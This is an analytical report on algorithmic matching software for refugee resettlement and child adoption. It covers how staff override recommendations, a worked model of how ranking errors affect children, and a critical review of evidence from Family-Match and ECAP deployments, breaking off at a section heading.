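Most of the evidence for these programs comes from simulations that reassign refugees who have already been placed. Ahani, Andersson and colleagues tested Annie on 498 working-age refugees whom HIAS had placed in 2017. Their model predicted that 158 would find work within 90 days where HIAS had sent them, and 159 did. When Annie reassigned all 498 within the same capacities and to places with the services they required, the model predicted that 208 would find work. The gain of 50 jobs is a prediction, since the reassignment was only simulated.

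The gain also depended on the placement rules. Without restrictions, the program sent many single people to three places where jobs were easy to find and larger families elsewhere, which an agency might think unfair. The advertised gain of 22% to 38% covers results under milder rules against this. When the researchers required an average family size of three in every location, the gain fell to between 7% and 12%, or no set of placements could meet all the rules.

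The Swiss trial measured outcomes for refugees. Between January 2020 and June 2023, a computer randomly assigned refugee cases to one of two types of recommendation. Half were recommended the canton that GeoMatch had chosen to maximise employment. The other half were recommended a canton drawn at random from the available places, which approximated the usual procedure. The two groups had separate but identical quotas, so GeoMatch couldn't do better just by sending more people to cantons with strong economies.

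| Program | Kind of evidence | Outcome | Comparison | With the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoMatch, Switzerland | Simulated | Share employed | 15% | 26% |
| GeoMatch, Switzerland | Measured | Share of months worked over three years | 22.3% | 24.5% |
| GeoMatch, Switzerland | Measured | Families with an adult in work after three years | 47.7% | 52.9% |
| Annie, HIAS | Simulated | Refugees in work after 90 days | 158 | 208 |
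| Annie 2.0, HIAS | Simulated | Share of the best possible employment | About 90% | Over 98% |

The simulated Swiss figures, from Stanford University's *An AI Solution for Refugee Resettlement*, amount to a 73% gain. The trial found a gain of about 10% in months worked, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to roughly 20%. The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ, and because the trial restricted the program with nationality quotas and gave it only half the places. Still, an agency that bought the software because of the simulated gain would have been disappointed.

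In the trial, the program produced no detectable gain for refugees placed in 2020 and 2021, but a gain of 3.9 percentage points in months worked for those placed in 2022 and 2023. Bansak and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, but they offer a good explanation. The models were trained on employment data from before the pandemic. During the pandemic, refugees placed in cantons near the top of the program's ranking did no better than those placed in cantons somewhat lower down. Officers still placed people in the highly ranked cantons, which a simulation could not have shown. They had no way of knowing that these placements weren't helping, because the outcome took three years to appear.

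### What 97% agreement means

The officers in the Swiss trial didn't know which recommendations came from GeoMatch and which were random, because both appeared on the same screen in the same format. They accepted 97% overall, which means they rejected about 60 of the 2,000 cases that the researchers analysed. Even if all 60 had been random recommendations, the officers would still have accepted about 94% of the randomly chosen cantons.

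A high acceptance rate is therefore not evidence that a recommendation is good, or that the person accepting it has checked it. But the officers weren't necessarily deferring to the recommendations, because they had little basis for their own judgement. They place refugees in Swiss cantons using records, without meeting them, and ignore their preferences apart from a few legal exceptions. The trial also left out refugees whom the law required the officers to place in a particular canton. For the rest, the officers would have chosen roughly at random within the quotas anyway.

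Bansak and colleagues conclude that predictive tools can improve decisions when they support human decision-makers rather than replace them. The trial provides little evidence that the officers improved on the software, though their overrides may have mattered a great deal to the families affected. It had no automatic version for comparison, and the officers rejected the recommendations for only about 60 families.

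### What placement staff could change

HIAS staff can change Annie's recommended placements as well as accept or reject them. Each family appears as a tile inside a location. When staff drag a tile to another location, the family's score and the total score update, and the tile turns red if the new location lacks something the family needs. Staff can then lock a placement and have the program rearrange the other families around it. The published accounts describe these controls but not how often staff used them.

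The program accepts a locked placement even if it breaks a rule. Ahani and Trapp (2021), in *Human-Centric Decision Support Tools*, give the example of a family whose language nobody at a location speaks, but staff may know that people there speak one close enough to it. In 2017, before HIAS had the software, its manual placements broke service rules 38 times, and 26 of those involved language. Some were probably oversights by staff with too much to remember, and others may have been based on this kind of local knowledge. The records don't show which were which, and a program that always enforced the rules would have prevented both.

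Showing staff a score can also encourage bad overrides. Ahani, Gölz and colleagues worried that showing the plain employment score in Annie 2.0 would tempt staff to move each family to its best city, using up places that later arrivals needed more. They kept the score but coloured each family's tile by a second score, adjusted for that later need. The tile turns a paler green when an officer drags it to a city where the adjusted score is lower.

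Staff can also correct the program's assumptions. In 2017, refugee arrivals reached only 65% of the approved capacity because the new American administration had cut admissions. Software that used the original number would have reserved good places for people who never came. The government lowered the capacities in March, but HIAS had known of plans for drastic cuts since January. Annie 2.0 lets staff enter their own forecast, which improves every placement in the following weeks instead of only one.

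Some overrides are right even though they lower the score. Annie maximises employment after 90 days because American agencies collect no other outcome systematically. If an officer sends a family to a city with a clinic that one of the children needs, the score will fall. Employment predictions also omit the strain on local offices, which a burst of arrivals can overburden, as *Dynamic Matching with Post-allocation Service and its Application to Refugee Resettlement* (2024) points out. Danish researchers have raised a similar objection to software for jobseekers. They argue in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers take a stand on algorithm design for job centers* that, for the most vulnerable people, quickly establishing how long a case will take may be a better goal than finding a job.

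### Advice that fits a stereotype

Staff may have good or bad reasons for following software in some cases and not in others. **Selective adherence** means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person's group. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested for it in the Netherlands.

The first experiment, with 605 people, tested for automation bias. Participants saw a prediction along with other information that cast doubt on it. Those who believed the prediction came from an algorithm followed it no more than those who believed it came from a human expert. This is evidence against people trusting algorithms more than experts, but participants could still have relied too much on both.

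In the second experiment, 904 people followed advice more readily when it fitted a group stereotype, again whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and didn't find this pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. The civil servants may also have been more careful about how their answers looked, which an experiment on hypothetical cases can't rule out.

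Selective adherence could lead to unequal results even when the match score is fair. Suppose a caseworker doubts that single men make good adoptive parents. She accepts the ranking when a single man comes ninth, but when he comes first, she rereads his file to look for a problem. The teams in Douglas County similarly looked for faults only in scores they disagreed with, though not necessarily because of stereotypes. An agency could check for such bias by comparing how often caseworkers pass over top-ranked single applicants and top-ranked couples.

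### Why staff override some systems and not others

What staff know about the person is probably the best explanation for the contrast between the two Swiss systems. Placement officers had a file and a quota, while employment caseworkers met their clients and had opinions about which course would suit them. Employment caseworkers could also ignore the software without any effort, because they could decide without consulting it. Placement officers had to assign every refugee to a canton, and replacing the one the screen already proposed took some effort.

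Knowledge of the client can't be the whole explanation, because Polish counsellors also interviewed their clients and almost never changed the category. They may have lacked time, or worried about being blamed if they changed a category and the client stayed out of work. If they accepted the category, they could blame the computer. The Polish figures don't show how much each reason mattered. Having to justify an override may discourage some people, but it doesn't always make overrides rare, as Allegheny's mandatory screen-ins showed.

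An adoption caseworker deciding whom to call has a score and some paperwork about strangers, much like a Swiss placement officer. After two interviews and a home visit, she knows things that no questionnaire recorded, as the counsellors in Flanders do. She is therefore likely to follow the list closely at first and depart from it more freely later, when overriding it matters less because most families have already dropped out. An agency that wants to learn from its override rate should calculate it separately for the calls and for the final choice.

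## How a ranking error travels through the investigation of families

If a caseworker follows a ranked list closely when she starts calling families and relies more on her own findings later, she will catch some of the list's errors and never come across others. How much the child loses depends largely on how common suitable families are and how many families the caseworker has time to investigate.

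Dierks and colleagues' mathematical model of adoption search can be used to estimate this roughly, although it assumes that the list is in the right order.

### The search model

At each step of the model, a caseworker takes up the case of one randomly selected child, and each type of family is available with probability $\lambda$. The child places a value on each type of family, and each family places a value on each type of child. Staying unmatched is worth 0 to both. The child and the caseworker are a single agent in the model, so the caseworker wants exactly what is good for the child.

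The caseworker must investigate a family before placing a child with it. She finds the family suitable with probability $p$, the same for every child and family, which represents everything the files leave out. Families become interested because of a child's age, sex, ethnicity and known disabilities, and only closer contact shows whether the match would work. Each investigation takes time for both the caseworker and the family.

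A family is both available and suitable with probability $\lambda p$. If the child prefers $b$ other interested families, the chance that the child is still unmatched after all of them is

$$(1-\lambda p)^b$$

With three preferred families, and with $\lambda$ and $p$ both at 0.5 as in the paper's computer experiments, that chance is 42%.

In the family-driven version, the caseworker investigates every interested family at once and picks the best of those that prove suitable. In the caseworker-driven version, she investigates them one by one from the top and stops at the first suitable family. If the same families are interested, the child ends up with the same one either way, but the costs differ. The child's expected gain in one step is

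$$\text{all at once: } \lambda\sum_f(\beta_f\,p\,v_f-\kappa) \qquad\quad \text{one by one: } \lambda\sum_f\beta_f\,(p\,v_f-\kappa)$$

Here $v_f$ is the value of family $f$ to the child, $\kappa$ is the loss to the child from an investigation, and $\beta_f$ is the chance that no preferred family has taken the child. In the one-by-one formula, $\beta_f$ also multiplies $\kappa$, because the caseworker investigates family $f$ only if no preferred family has taken the child. With five available families and $p$ at 0.5, she carries out 1.9 investigations on average instead of five.

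Avoiding fruitless investigations also changes which children families are willing to consider. Under family-driven search, a family that is fourth in line for a popular child goes through the investigation even though another family is usually chosen, so it may stop responding. Under caseworker-driven search, it hears about the child only if the families ahead of it have dropped out. In the experiments with the least patient participants, families were interested in an average of 43.5 of the 50 types of child under caseworker-driven search and 35.9 under family-driven search.

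The main theorem compares equilibria, in which no child or family could do better by changing whom it is willing to consider. Moving from a family-driven equilibrium to a caseworker-driven one can sometimes help someone without hurting anyone else, but the reverse move never can. In about 22% of the 12,800 simulated markets, every caseworker-driven equilibrium was better for somebody and worse for nobody than every family-driven one.

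A child can still do worse when caseworkers lead the search. Dierks and colleagues describe a case in which two families prefer the same child. Under family-driven search, the family that usually loses out gives up on that child and adopts another. Under caseworker-driven search, that family loses little by waiting, so if it is patient, it holds out for the popular child and the other child is not adopted. They also prove that no child loses out in this way if families are impatient enough, which they think is closer to real life.

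The theorem assumes that the make-up of the pool of families stays stable, that there is a single value of $p$, and that participants know what each match would be worth. It also assumes that the caseworker contacts families in the order that is truly best for the child.

### When the caseworker doesn't know what a match is worth

To show that starting with the best family is right, Dierks and colleagues treat the search as a "Pandora's box" problem. The economist Martin Weitzman introduced it in 1979, according to the survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023). A searcher faces closed boxes with unknown prizes, pays to open each one, and can keep one prize from the boxes she has opened. The best rule is to give every box a reservation value, open the boxes in descending order of that value, and stop when the best prize so far beats the reservation values of all the boxes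 left. For a family that is either suitable or not, the reservation value is

$$v_f - \frac{\kappa}{p}$$

When $p$ is the same for everyone, this gives the same order as $v_f$, but when $p$ varies, the order can change. Suppose an investigation costs 1. A family worth 10 to the child, with a 20% chance of proving suitable, has a reservation value of 5. A family worth 8, with an 80% chance, has a reservation value of 6.75, so the caseworker should call it first. A score that measures only how good the match would be if the family proved suitable puts these two families in the wrong order, even if every score is accurate.

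An appendix to the paper considers this kind of uncertainty. Compatibility is a matter of degree, and neither side knows the value of a match before the investigation. Much of the paper's mathematics no longer holds when this is taken into account. If families differ in how likely they are to be suitable or available, there may be no equilibrium in which everyone sticks to a fixed choice of partners. Dierks and colleagues still expect uncertainty to favour one-by-one search, because the caseworker can find out how one family turned out before deciding whether to call another, and she can return to an earlier one.

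This is a good argument when her expectations are uncertain but not biased. It works less well when the list is consistently wrong in one direction, because she then learns only about the families the list puts in front of her. Theorists have only recently begun to study search with misleading labels. *Pandora with Inaccurate Priors* (2025) describes itself as the first work on boxes whose labels give the wrong odds. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) drops the odds and judges a search rule by its worst-case regret, which is the furthest it can fall short of what someone who knew every box's contents would achieve. A caseworker with a secret match score is in much the same position as these searchers, though neither paper is about adoption.

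### What a wrong order costs the child

Dierks and colleagues don't calculate the effect of ranking families in the wrong order. The figures from here on use their $p$ and set $\lambda$ to 1, which means every family on the list is available. These figures are illustrations, not findings about real agencies.

Suppose the software puts the best family for a child in fifth place instead of first. The caseworker works down the list, judges every family correctly and stops at the first suitable one. If each family independently has probability $p$ of being suitable, the chance that she places the child with the family in position $r$ is $p(1-p)^{r-1}$.

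| | Best family listed first | Best family listed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Half of families suitable ($p$ = 0.5) | 50% | 3.1% |
| One in five suitable ($p$ = 0.2) | 20% | 8.2% |

The error does more damage when the child is easier to place, because the caseworker is less likely to reach the fifth family. She almost always finds a suitable family among the first four if half the families are suitable, but she often has to continue to the fifth if only one in five is.

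If the caseworker has time to investigate all five families, the ranking error doesn't change the child's chance of finding a suitable one, which is 96.9% at the higher value of $p$ and 67.2% at the lower. But it does affect which family the child gets. Suppose the best family is worth 10 to the child, the other four are worth 6 each, half of families prove suitable, and each investigation subtracts 0.1 from that value.

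| Search | Chance of the best family | Expected value to the child, less costs |
|---|---|---|
| One by one, best family listed first | 50% | 7.62 |
| All five at once | 50% | 7.31 |
| One by one, best family listed fifth | 3.1% | 5.74 |

Searching one by one is slightly better for the child than investigating everyone when the list is correct, because it saves three investigations on average, but it is much worse with this error. Each investigation would have to cost about 0.6, or six times as much, before the badly ordered search did as well as investigating all five. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't apply to a caseworker whose list is wrong.

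Investigating all five families protects the child only if the caseworker then uses what she found to compare the suitable ones. If she chooses among them by match score instead, the best family's chance of being chosen drops back to 3.1%, and the extra investigations are wasted.

### Running out of time

A caseworker with dozens of cases may have time for only three investigations before she has to turn to another child. If one family in five is suitable, she finds a match 48.8% of the time ($1-0.8^3$). If two of the three top-ranked families are unwilling to take the child, only one investigation can succeed, and her chance falls to 20%. She would need five investigations to get back to 48.8%.

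In the original model, caseworkers never investigate families that aren't interested. But social workers told the Associated Press that Family-Match often led them to unwilling families, as FBC News reported.

The drop to 20% is a worst case, because a family that refuses during the first telephone call takes only a few minutes of the caseworker's time, and she can move on to the fourth name. But families can also refuse late in the process. In Kentucky, they decide only after the committee has selected them. A family that ticked "acceptable" for everything on its form may not think seriously about a particular child until then, when the agency has already done most of the work.

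### Visible and invisible errors

When the software ranks a family too high, it makes a **visible error**. The caseworker calls the family, reads its home study and interviews it, so she has several chances to notice the mistake. Ranking a family too low or filtering it out is an **invisible error**, because nothing in an ordinary search brings that family to her attention.

The caseworker's checks won't catch every visible error. Suppose one in five families ranked first is suitable, and she accepts all of the suitable families and 10% of the unsuitable ones. Out of 100 families ranked first, she accepts 20 suitable and 8 unsuitable, so 28.6% of those she accepts are unsuitable. If trust in the ranking makes her less critical and she accepts 30% of the unsuitable families, she accepts 24 of them, and the unsuitable share rises to 54.5%.

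Nobody has measured these rates for caseworkers. The fingerprint examiners who wrongly matched prints near the top of a list give some reason to think that a high rank can make a professional less careful, but their errors don't show how large the effect would be for caseworkers. It is also optimistic to assume that the caseworker never turns away a suitable family. If she turned away a fifth of them, the shares of approved families who are unsuitable would rise to 33.3% and 60%.

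Relaxed checks do less harm when the ranking is good. If half of top-ranked families were suitable, 9.1% of the families the caseworker accepted would be unsuitable with strict checks, and 23.1% with relaxed ones. Whether an agency should worry about its caseworkers' trust in the list therefore depends on how good the list is, which few agencies can tell.

Relaxed checks can also be mistaken for success. The next table uses the earlier example, in which the caseworker has time for three investigations and one family in five is suitable. It applies the same error rate to every family she investigates.

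| Unsuitable families she accepts | Child placed | Placed with a suitable family | Placed with an unsuitable family |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 0% |
| 10% | 63% | 45% | 18% |
| 30% | 82% | 37% | 45% |

As the checks get worse, the agency places more children but fewer of them with suitable families, because the caseworker stops at an unsuitable family before reaching a suitable one. If the agency judged its new software by the placement rate, the rise from 49% to 82% would look like an improvement.

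Even if a caseworker checks each family perfectly, she can miss a ranking error because she may never reach the family it moved down the list. In the search for a family for the nine-year-old boy who uses a wheelchair, family C is in third place because of an outdated age range. The caseworker reaches family C only if the first two families are unsuitable, which happens in 25% of searches if half of families are suitable and 64% if one in five is. On a longer list, a family in twentieth place would get a call only 1.4% of the time, even if just one in five families is suitable.

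Most of the safeguards around a placement also work only if somebody has considered the family. Florida's five-person committee, for instance, reviews a case only after a family has been turned down, so it has nothing to review if a family never heard about the boy.

Pennsylvania's experience fits this pattern. Slaugh and colleagues report that, before the redesign, a faulty implementation of the scoring rule sent caseworkers illogical recommendations. In a 2011 survey, only 32% of caseworkers agreed that the exchange did a good job of recommending the most suitable families, and none agreed strongly. The exchange gave up automated recommendations for more than two years, and its coordinators searched the forms by hand. Caseworkers could recognise a nonsensical match, but they had no way to report which good families the faulty code had left out.

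Data from Brazil give a rough idea of how many willing families a strict filter might hide. In *How the System Matches*, a thesis on the country's national adoption register, de Melo Costa (2026) analysed data on 38,535 children and 77,132 prospective parents from 2008 to 2024. In 21.7% of completed adoptions, the child fell outside the parents' stated preferences. Until 2018, caseworkers did the matching by hand, and they overrode stated preferences more often the longer the parents had been waiting. The algorithm that replaced them in 2019 keeps to the stated limits however long the wait. Parents were flexible about age and siblings but not about gender.

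The 21.7% counts only families who were asked and then adopted, so it doesn't measure how many families were open to a child outside their limits. It does show that stated limits are often not firm. If families are never asked again, the program can't distinguish those whose limits would have softened after two years from those whose limits would have stayed the same.

### The same family on many lists

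So far the error has affected one child. But scoring errors tend to repeat because the same form supplies the data for every child's score, and in Pennsylvania a small share of families filled the top places on all the lists.

Suppose a family that overstated its willingness on a questionnaire ranks in the top three for 20 children, and each child's caseworker has time to investigate three families. Each child loses one of those investigations to this family. If one family in five is suitable, each child's chance of a match falls from 48.8% to 36%. Over the 20 children, that is about 2.6 fewer matches.

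Repetition also makes the error easier to catch, if someone looks at more than one list. Slaugh and colleagues recommended matching children in small batches so that the exchange's coordinators could see which families came up too often and check whether they suited so many children. Managers settled on monthly meetings. A caseworker who sees only one list can't tell whether the family at the top suits her child or wrongly comes first for everyone.

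If the family at the top of many lists really is excellent, the children compete for it. Highsmith (2024), in *A Dynamic Matching Framework for Faster Child Adoptions*, proposes that the agency coordinate its offers centrally so that later offers are no more attractive than early ones, which gives families a reason to accept early. In his simulations, this produced at least 25% more placements than uncoordinated matching, even when the agency's predictions of what families wanted were only loosely related to their actual preferences.

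That result suggests that coordination can make up for a good deal of inaccuracy. But the errors Highsmith tested concern what families want. He assumes that the agency knows how good each home would be for each child, and a match score may get that wrong.

### Lost weeks and broken placements

The time a child loses to a bad list is hard to notice or blame on the software, because searches are slow anyway. At Kentucky's limit of 15 working days for each committee selection, three families that fall through one after another could use up nine weeks. Georgia DHS's policy *11.7 Child Specific Recruitment Efforts* instructs case managers to prepare the child for a search that may take months. Highsmith notes that in 2022 the median child waiting for adoption in the United States had already waited more than 29 months.

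Better information seems to shorten the search. In the simulation by Slaugh and colleagues, rankings that used both age and special needs cut the average number of attempts before a successful adoption by 32% to 41%, compared with a search on only one of them. The reduction was 17% to 21% when families' reactions to individual children were harder to predict. The simulation treated each attempt as instantaneous, so it doesn't show how many weeks these reductions would save.

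The same researchers' analysis of children's outcomes gives a rough estimate of the harm from delay. Pennsylvania's managers had graded the outcomes from 0 for ageing out of care to 1 for adoption. Each additional year of age at registration lowered the expected outcome by 0.034 for an eight-year-old and by 0.087 for a 16-year-old. If waiting has the same effect as registering later, which the data can't confirm, losing two months lowers the expected outcome by about 0.006 for the eight-year-old and about 0.015 for the 16-year-old. These effects are small for one child and suggest that a few wasted calls matter much less than a placement with the wrong family, except for a teenager who is close to leaving care.

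If an unsuitable family passes the checks, the placement may still fail during the trial period, which Highsmith puts at six months in most states. The child then has to move again, and Highsmith cites paediatric research that links such disruptions to worse health. When the next search begins, the child is older and has a different record. On the Pennsylvania form, families can refuse a child who has had multiple placements or an earlier adoption disruption. So a placement that failed because the software wrongly rated the family can lower the child's match scores with other families.

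It is unclear how much this hurts the child's prospects. Among the Pennsylvania children, those with a history of several placements had slightly worse outcomes, but the 24.1% with an earlier adoption or disruption did not.

### Records that seem to confirm the ranking

A ranking error finally reaches the data that developers use for the next version of the software. These data are already affected by selective labels, and caseworkers' checks distort them further.

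If software ranked families no better than chance, and one family in five were suitable, the top-ranked family would be suitable in about 20 of 100 searches. Careful caseworkers would reject the other 80 top-ranked families and place children with the 20 suitable ones. If all 20 placements lasted, a developer who received only the placement records would see that every child placed with a top-ranked family had stayed there. The software would look accurate because of the caseworkers' good judgement. The 80 rejections would reveal the problem, but only if someone had recorded them.

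Careless checks of top-ranked families produce a different pattern. If caseworkers accept 30% of unsuitable families ranked first but only 10% of those further down, then 54.5% of placements with top-ranked families are unsuitable, compared with 28.6% of the others. An agency might notice that its top-ranked placements break down more often. It might also miss this, because searches that go far down a list tend to be for children with greater needs, whose placements are more likely to break down for other reasons.

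Recording the result of every recommendation, as Pennsylvania has begun to do, is a big improvement, but it still corrects one kind of error better than the other. Suppose the software estimates that 60% of experienced parents and 30% of first-time parents would be suitable for one group of children, when the true figures are 50% and 60%. Each list has five experienced couples at the top, followed by the first-time parents.

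Over 100 searches, caseworkers investigate about 194 experienced couples and find half of them suitable. The developer correctly lowers the estimate for experienced couples from 60% to 50%. But caseworkers find all five experienced couples unsuitable in only about three of the 100 searches, so they investigate only about three of the first-time couples ranked sixth. Even if all three prove suitable, three results are too few to move the estimate for first-time couples far from 30%. The next version therefore still ranks experienced couples first, and its predictions are now accurate for the families that caseworkers usually investigate. An agency with 100 such searches a year would need about ten years to collect 30 results for first-time couples ranked sixth.

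## What happened where family-matching software was deployed

The best results for family-matching software come from one Florida agency, where adoptions were well above the level predicted from state records. Georgia and Virginia very probably used the same product, but it led to one or two adoptions a year, and both states dropped it. Neither result comes from a randomised trial, so other causes could explain part of each.

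### A Florida agency that moved every search to a platform

In July 2018, a Florida agency covering several counties began replacing its email announcements with searches run by caseworkers. Its leaders, frustrated by how hard it was to find adoptive families, required every caseworker to use a platform that ranks families for a child. Dierks and colleagues followed 335 of the agency's children. By February 2023, families had adopted 165 of them, 146 through the platform and 19 through other routes such as word of mouth.

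To estimate how many adoptions the usual methods would have produced, the researchers fitted a Cox proportional hazards model to the federal records of 9,544 Florida children. The **adoption hazard** is the rate at which children who are still waiting get adopted at a given moment. The model starts from a rate $h_0(t)$ that is common to all children and depends on the time $t$ since the court order. It then multiplies that rate up or down according to the child's characteristics:

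$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,\exp(\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \cdots)$$

The characteristics were sex, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, disability and the year of the court order. A disability diagnosis, for example, multiplied the hazard of adoption by 0.89, and being Black multiplied it by 0.67. Adding up the predicted chances for the agency's children gives the expected number of adoptions.

| Time since court order | Expected adoptions | Actual adoptions | Difference |
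|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 95.3 | 138 | 44.8% more |
| Three years | 111.8 | 162 | 44.9% more |

In a second analysis, the researchers pooled the two sets of records and estimated the agency's effect directly. Children at the agency had a 54% higher adoption hazard than similar children in the state records. If 2% of waiting children elsewhere were adopted in a given month, about 3% would be adopted at the agency. Total adoptions would rise by less than 54%, because faster adoptions leave fewer children waiting. If a third of children would otherwise be adopted within three years, a 54% higher hazard raises the share to $1-(2/3)^{1.54}$, or 46%, which is about 39% more adoptions.

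The federal records don't identify Florida's separate child welfare districts, called circuits, so the statewide group includes the agency's own children. This overlap makes any real difference between the agency and the rest of the state look smaller.

### What else could explain the Florida result

The gain calls for caution because it appeared during the pandemic, when adoptions slowed sharply in the rest of Florida. In the first federal fiscal year after the switch, the agency's adoption hazard was about a third lower than the rest of the state's, and in the second it was about a fifth higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the 2021 fiscal year, the agency's hazard was nearly 2.9 times the rest of the state's.

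Dierks and colleagues suggest that staff needed time to learn the system, and that staff shortages may have affected one-by-one search less. The agency may also have been less disrupted by the pandemic, with fewer vacancies or a faster local court.

The records also cover different periods. The state data ended in September 2021, while the agency's ran to February 2023. For the last 16 months, the benchmark is therefore a projection from a very bad period for adoptions. When the researchers ended both datasets in September 2021, the agency's lead at three years fell to 25.2% (117 adoptions against 93.5 expected). Its lead at one year was almost zero (51 adoptions against 50.3 expected).

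Florida's annual reports do identify circuits, so a rough before-and-after comparison is possible. They give the share of children legally free for adoption on 1 July whose adoption is final by the following 30 June. In the four years before the switch, the agency's circuit was near average, at 3% above the state average with a mean rank of 9.25 out of 19. In the five years from July 2019, it was about 15% above, with a mean rank of 5.6. But the circuit's own rate rose only slightly, and the gap widened mostly because the state average fell. These rates also dilute any effect of the platform, because more than half of the children counted probably had a relative or foster parent ready to adopt them.

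In July 2018, caseworkers got a searchable database, a ranking and a new way of approaching families, and were ordered to use all three. Dierks and colleagues say they can't fully separate the platform's effect from that of the search method, or rule out other differences between this agency and the rest of Florida. For instance, their model doesn't control for sibling groups or behaviour problems.

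The extra attention alone might have raised adoptions. Dierks and colleagues cite an experiment with over 1,000 children in which skilled recruiters from the Wendy's Wonderful Kids programme made an adoptive placement 1.7 times as likely. They also cite a study from 2000 of the longest-waiting children in New York, whose caseworkers were pessimistic about adoption and neglected the search tools they had. Requiring such caseworkers to run a search for every child could raise adoptions even if the software listed families in random order.

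### Was the platform Family-Match?

Dierks and colleagues don't name the platform, but there is strong evidence that it was Family-Match. The unnamed platform produced its first matches around 1 July 2018, and CCKids, a Florida agency, announced the launch of a Family-Match pilot in the state in a notice dated 12 July 2018, *Match making comes to the world of adoption*. Like Family-Match, the platform uses a proprietary algorithm to calculate a compatibility score from questionnaires. The adoptive father the researchers quote praising the platform also appears in a post by Adoption-Share, the nonprofit behind Family-Match.

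Family-Match cites the study on its website as evidence of a "nearly 25% increase in finalized adoptions" for the children who are hardest to place. That figure is well below 44.9% and may come from an earlier version of the analysis. The description is also too narrow, because the study covered every child for whom the agency needed to search for a family, including those who were easier to place.

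The developer's figures for Florida have no comparison group. In its March 2022 slides for the National Governors Association, Adoption-Share reported more than 700 children matched, 450 placed and 310 adopted, with "100% participation" by the state's circuits. Participation was low outside the one agency. Dierks and colleagues found that elsewhere in Florida, the platform matched 66 (about 5%) of the 1,281 children who needed a search and whose parents lost their rights in the 2020 fiscal year.

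The slides also give the children a "base rate" of zero because most workers thought nobody would ever adopt them. But the Florida benchmark predicts that about a third of the agency's children would have been adopted within three years anyway. Adoption-Share's advertised saving of $38 million similarly assumes that each of the 310 adopted children would otherwise have stayed in foster care for eight years, at $15,480 a year. In the Florida study, 162 children were adopted within three years, only about 50 more than the benchmark predicted. If the same share of adoptions were additional statewide, they would account for roughly $12 million, plus whatever the state saved because other adoptions happened sooner.

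Family-Match's sales leaflet, *Family Match Info Sheet* (2022), advertises that agencies have increased adoptions "by up to 50%". That wording could apply even if only one agency had a 50% rise and the others had none.

### The pilots in Georgia, Virginia and Tennessee

Georgia began piloting Family-Match in December 2021 in three of the state's 14 regions and two private placement agencies, according to the Georgia Division of Family & Children Services. Virginia also ran a pilot. In a 2023 Associated Press investigation, Ho and Burke reported that each trial produced only one or two adoptions a year. Those figures came from Family-Match's own data, which the AP obtained through public records requests, according to FBC News, and the developer had little reason to undercount its successes. Tennessee cancelled its pilot before launch because of technical problems.

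Social workers in Georgia, Virginia and Florida told the Associated Press that Family-Match wasn't useful and led them to unwilling families. One critic was Connie Going, a Florida social worker whose own adoption story inspired the tool, according to Ramirez, the founder of Adoption-Share. "It's wasted time for social workers and wasted emotional experiences for children," Going said, as quoted in the Taipei Times.

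Virginia's social workers also said that the software matched every child with the same group of parents, according to the Frederick Lantern's retelling of the investigation. A scoring rule can cause this if a few families score well with every child, as happened in Pennsylvania. But a small pool of families would look the same to a caseworker, because even a perfect ranking would keep returning the same names if only 30 families had registered.

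Florida agencies were more favourable, telling the Associated Press that the tool gave them access to a broader pool of parents. The Frederick Lantern reports that the head of the organisation that handles adoptions in Jacksonville said it helped social workers make better decisions, but that her agency declined to provide statistics. Ramirez declined an interview but said by email that Family-Match is valuable and helpful "to users actively using it".

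Her qualification has some merit, and the pilots may also have been too short. Dierks and colleagues examined activity logs for 58 of the Florida agency's cases, covering 96 children. The median time was 52 days from first viewing the list to choosing a family, 67 days from that choice to the child moving in, and 230 days from the move to the adoption. The 27 cases that ended in adoption took an average of 432 days from case opening to adoption. A one-year pilot would have ended before most of its adoptions were final. The Florida agency had no clear advantage in its first two years either.

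Georgia's trial was also small. About 300 children in the state were awaiting adoption when it began. If they were spread evenly, only about 64 lived in the three pilot regions, so even a good result would have been a handful of adoptions. Virginia's result is harder to excuse, because its test lasted two years by the Frederick Lantern's account and produced only one adoption. A longer trial wouldn't have resolved the complaint about unwilling families, since caseworkers learn of a refusal within days or weeks.

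Both states have since gone back to Adoption-Share. Georgia signed a new agreement in July 2023, after Ramirez met a member of the governor's staff and asked legislators for $250,000 to expand the programme statewide. A state official told the Associated Press that Georgia was using the software for free. In Florida, a charity's grant paid for Family-Match until October 2022, and the state awarded Adoption-Share a $350,000 contract a year later.

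Virginia now pays for a different Adoption-Share product, the Faster Families Highway, an online portal through which local departments recruit and approve foster families, according to the Virginia Department of Social Services' *Annual Report on the Adoption of Children with Special Needs* (2025). By the end of April 2025, 5,536 potential foster families had entered the portal, and local departments had recruited 1,240 and approved 221. The state calls this a great success and has budgeted $338,600 for the portal in the 2026 fiscal year. More approved families would help any search, but these numbers don't show whether match scores can be used to pick the right one.

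### ECAP's results in Kansas

The evidence for ECAP concerns foster placements. Terry Moore and Tom McDonald of the University of Kansas evaluated its use at TFI, the agency that developed it. Children whom staff placed with the program's help moved 22% less often than children placed without it, and found permanent homes 53 days sooner.

KCUR's *Online Tool Helps Match Foster Children, Families* (2014) reports that TFI began developing the program about two years earlier and later turned to a business centre at the university. TFI and the centre created Foster Care Technologies, the company that sells ECAP. The university published the two figures in a 2019 press release about the company's new contract in Maine. Its connection to the seller makes the design of the comparison more important, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. The press release describes the other group only as children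 placed "without the system's aid".

How staff decided when to use the program could account for the whole difference. Suppose ECAP has no effect, and children average one later move after a planned placement and two after an emergency one. If 70% of the placements made with ECAP are planned, those children average 1.3 moves. If only a third of the other placements are planned, because staff in a hurry skip the program, those children average 1.67. The ECAP group would then have 22% fewer moves. A fair comparison would have to match children on how urgently they needed a home, as well as on their age and needs.

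The 53 days are harder to attribute to a list of foster homes. In child welfare, the term "permanent home" usually covers a return to the child's own parents, which depends on the parents and the court. A stable foster placement might help by keeping the child near family and services, but the faster cases could also have been simpler from the start.

Nor can the Kansas figures be carried over to Maine's adoption version without new data.

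### Pennsylvania's caseworkers and children

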